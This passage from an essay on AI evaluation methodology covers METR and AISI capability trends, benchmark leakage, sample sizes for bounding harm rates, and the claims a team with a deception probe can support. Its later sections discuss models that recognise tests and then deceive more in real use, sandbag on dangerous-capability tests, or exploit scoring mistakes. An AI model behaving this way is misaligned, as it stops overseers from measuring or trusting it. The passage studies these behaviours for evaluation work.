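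Cross-validation can't show which curve is right beyond the longest task. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so no held-out family can test a prediction for 40 or 50 hours. The upper part of the interval for Mythos Preview therefore depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

### When the tasks or the model change

Revising a test changes the test distribution. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new suite, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days.

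METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this accounted for only a small part of the difference. Comparing a new model's score on the larger suite with an old model's score on the smaller one would therefore mix a change in ability with a change in the test. METR avoided this for 14 models by retesting them.

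AISI's trend estimates show a different kind of instability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than the trend predicted.

Leaving out one past model at a time showed that the fit didn't depend on any single model. It couldn't show how well the trend would predict later models. That would have required a forward test, which would also have been very imprecise with so few models.

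### Public tasks and private ones

Evaluators can avoid some reuse by separating the data they use for tuning from the data they use for scoring. METR chooses the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) on a small development set, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. This keeps METR's own adjustments from inflating the score, but it doesn't show what the model's developer trained on.

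The method Dobriban describes for setting a refusal threshold has the same weakness. Its guarantee requires that nobody trained the model on the prompts used to set the threshold, and an outside evaluator can rarely confirm this for public prompts.

METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks and asked people not to train on them. Removing these tasks usually changed a model's horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five tasks taken from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these five, which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed every time.

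Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's analyst suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Opus 4.6 also seems unusually good at optimisation problems like these.

The comparison can't distinguish these explanations from leakage, because all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public. Removing the public tasks therefore also removes a whole type of task. METR would need new, private tasks of the same type to find out whether the skill carries over.

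### Test tasks and real work

Both organisations describe how their tests differ from deployment, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so real companies should be harder to attack. But AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its separate cyber tasks to keep results comparable over time, and it says this limit understates what recent models can do.

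METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas real work usually depends on earlier conversations, other people and goals that are hard to score. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It adds that developers can turn any automatically scored task into training material. Even private tests may therefore resemble training tasks more than real work.

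Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. I think this goes too far. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, which is some evidence that the growth isn't specific to its own tasks. But the criticism is fair when applied to people who take a 16-hour horizon to mean that a model can take over ordinary jobs of that length.

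In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the difference. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while they continued to improve on tasks with checkable answers. A suite of only checkable tasks would have missed this weakness.

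Harmful prompts in benchmarks also differ from the questions people ask chatbots in deployment. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. Measured by the words they use, benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real questions. A neural measure of meaning gave almost the same result. But most real questions are harmless, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

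### What a clean benchmark proves

Even if a benchmark meets all these assumptions, its size limits what it can prove. Kaur calculates how much a result without failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and the evaluator wants to know which. The chance of n harmless answers in a row is 0.99ⁿ in the first case and 0.995ⁿ in the second. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

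(0.99/0.995)ⁿ.

If a model passes all n independent prompts, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% are multiplied by (0.99/0.995)^n. For the odds to fall tenfold, this factor has to equal 0.1, so n = ln 0.1 / ln(0.99/0.995) ≈ 457.1, and the evaluator needs 458 prompts. Someone who began with even odds would then give the 1% rate a probability of about 9%.

A good model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only a 10% chance of giving 458 harmless answers in a row. With one failure, the result changes the odds fivefold instead of tenfold, and with three failures it hardly favours either rate.

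An evaluator should therefore plan for some failures. With 2,000 prompts, a rule that passes any model with at most 12 failures would accept a model with a 0.5% failure rate about 79% of the time and one with a 1% failure rate about 4% of the time. Comparing two models takes more data. According to Kaur, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two rates requires 3,679 prompts per model.

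The number of prompts grows as harm becomes rarer. In each row of the table, the alternative is half the harm rate shown:

| Harm rate to argue against | Clean prompts for a twofold change in odds | Clean prompts for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. That is too few to show a tenfold change for harm rates below about 0.005%, or even a twofold change below about 0.0014%. Running more prompts would lower these limits only in proportion. For rarer harms, the evaluator needs another kind of evidence, but nobody knows which catastrophic harms are this rare.

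High reliability is hard to measure for the same reason. METR estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. That is close to the 299 cases without failure needed to bound an error rate at 1%. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the suite, since otherwise even a perfect model could appear to fall short of 99%.

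Related prompts further increase the number required. If the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9, which suggests 870 prompts instead of 458. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives about 660. As with the probe, an effective sample size is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no failures.

Kaur also concludes, correctly, that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. But a single failure can also favour the lower rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts and the same two rates, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Exactly one failure favours it by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% failure rate would usually fail about five times.

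Skilled testers can get more evidence from far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's invented cases, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5, so a high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a campaign informative. The evaluator has to measure that rate on a model known to be unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains 100 prompts, because each prompt builds on the last.

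Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company that may benefit if customers distrust simple benchmarks. But anyone can check the formula by hand, and Kaur defends benchmarks for common harms. The harm rates are a weaker part of the argument, since Kaur has to assume them.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. This undermines a test if the model behaves differently when it recognises one. For example, a model might deceive users in 20% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of test conversations and mistakes 10% of real ones for tests, it will deceive users in 2% of test conversations and 18% of real ones.

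No way of splitting the test data can reveal this difference, because every fold consists of test conversations and so has an expected rate of 2%. Leaving out whole conversations or templates doesn't help if all of them look like tests, and adding more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

Models can recognise many tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Later models are more capable, so they may well be better at recognising tests.

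In that experiment, researchers asked models directly, which doesn't show whether models think about being tested unprompted or act on it. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising tests, misaligned behaviour became more common in some settings. This suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test, although suppressing a representation can have other effects.

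Evaluation awareness also limits how much evidence a clean benchmark result provides. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising the whole benchmark as a test and answering every prompt harmlessly. A clean result then has a probability of at least 20% if the model is unsafe and at most 100% if it is safe, so it can raise the odds that the model is safe by at most a factor of five, even with a million prompts. Kaur makes the general point that if a model adopts one strategy for the whole test, that choice limits the information in all its answers.

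In tests of dangerous abilities, a model that recognises the test may do worse on purpose. If Mythos Preview did this in AISI's tests, its successes would still show what it can do, but its failures would be less reassuring. Models can also exploit mistakes in the scoring, which makes them look more capable than they are. METR searches for this automatically and has several people review the flagged runs.

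Evaluators can make tests look more like real use, or study records of real conversations where privacy rules allow it. They can also repeat the suppression experiment on their own tests. All of these require evidence about the model beyond the existing test scores.

The language model that the invented probe monitors might recognise the faulty-car scenario as a test. If it does, its activations may reflect role-play more than an attempt to deceive. The probe could then work perfectly on the test and still miss deception in real conversations.

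### What the team with the probe may claim

In the most favourable version of the example, the probe flagged all 1,200 turns correctly, which gave a 95% upper limit of 7.2% on its error rate in conversations from the same four templates.

For new templates, the evaluator has only four results. Success on all four supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the probe works on at least 47% of templates, since 0.47⁴ is about 5%.

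Even this figure is too favorable, because the team trained the probe on the same four templates and didn't choose them at random. To get four relevant results, the team would have to train four probes, each on three of the templates, and test each probe on the template left out. Each result would then measure a different probe.

If the four successes are valid, the evaluator may write:

> The probe made no errors in 40 conversations, so we have 95% confidence that it makes a wrong flag in at most 7.2% of new conversations written from these four templates in equal numbers. This bound assumes that the conversations are independent and that nobody used them to train, tune or choose the probe. It applies to the tested version of the language model. We have not measured the probe's performance on other templates or with real users.

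She may not write:

> The probe detects deception with more than 99.7% accuracy.

The second claim comes from the 0.25% limit for independent turns and treats the four templates as a sample of all deception. Changing one number wouldn't fix the claim, because the team has no data for estimating accuracy in deployment.

The team could have supported a broader claim with the same number of conversations. If they had written one conversation from each of 40 templates and kept all 40 templates out of training, the 7.2% limit would apply to new templates from the same source. Writing 40 templates takes more work than writing four, but it broadens the claim much more than adding conversations to the old templates. The team would still need real conversations to learn about real users.

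### What small tests are good for

Small in-distribution tests can find common failures with little effort. If a probe fails in 10% of conversations, testing it on 29 independent conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure rate of 20%, 14 conversations are enough. A team doesn't need a precise estimate of the error rate to know that something is wrong, and it can fix the failure before running a larger test.

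Poor results on familiar data are also more informative than good ones. Leakage and similarity to the training data usually make a test easier, so a model that fails anyway will probably do no better on unfamiliar cases. The evaluator should first rule out exceptions, such as the leave-one-out fault that can rank every case wrongly.

A fixed set of cases also helps catch regressions, which are things that worked before an update but fail after it. If an update breaks the probe on 10% of conversations, a set of 40 independent conversations has a 98.5% chance of including at least one new failure. The probe always gives the same output for the same activations, so a new wrong flag on stored data is a real change.

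Language models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so one new failure may be due to chance. If six cases change from right to wrong and none change the other way, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided only about 3% of the time. With five cases, the figure is about 6%. The team can keep using the same conversations to check for new failures, but after many rounds of fixes the score will no longer be a fair estimate of the error rate.

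Comparing results case by case can detect changes that separate intervals would miss. When METR moved to new testing software, GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes (interval 4.2 to 18.1) to 6.0 minutes (interval 2.8 to 12.4). The intervals overlapped heavily, but GPT-4o scored significantly better under the old software in a paired test on tasks it had attempted under both.
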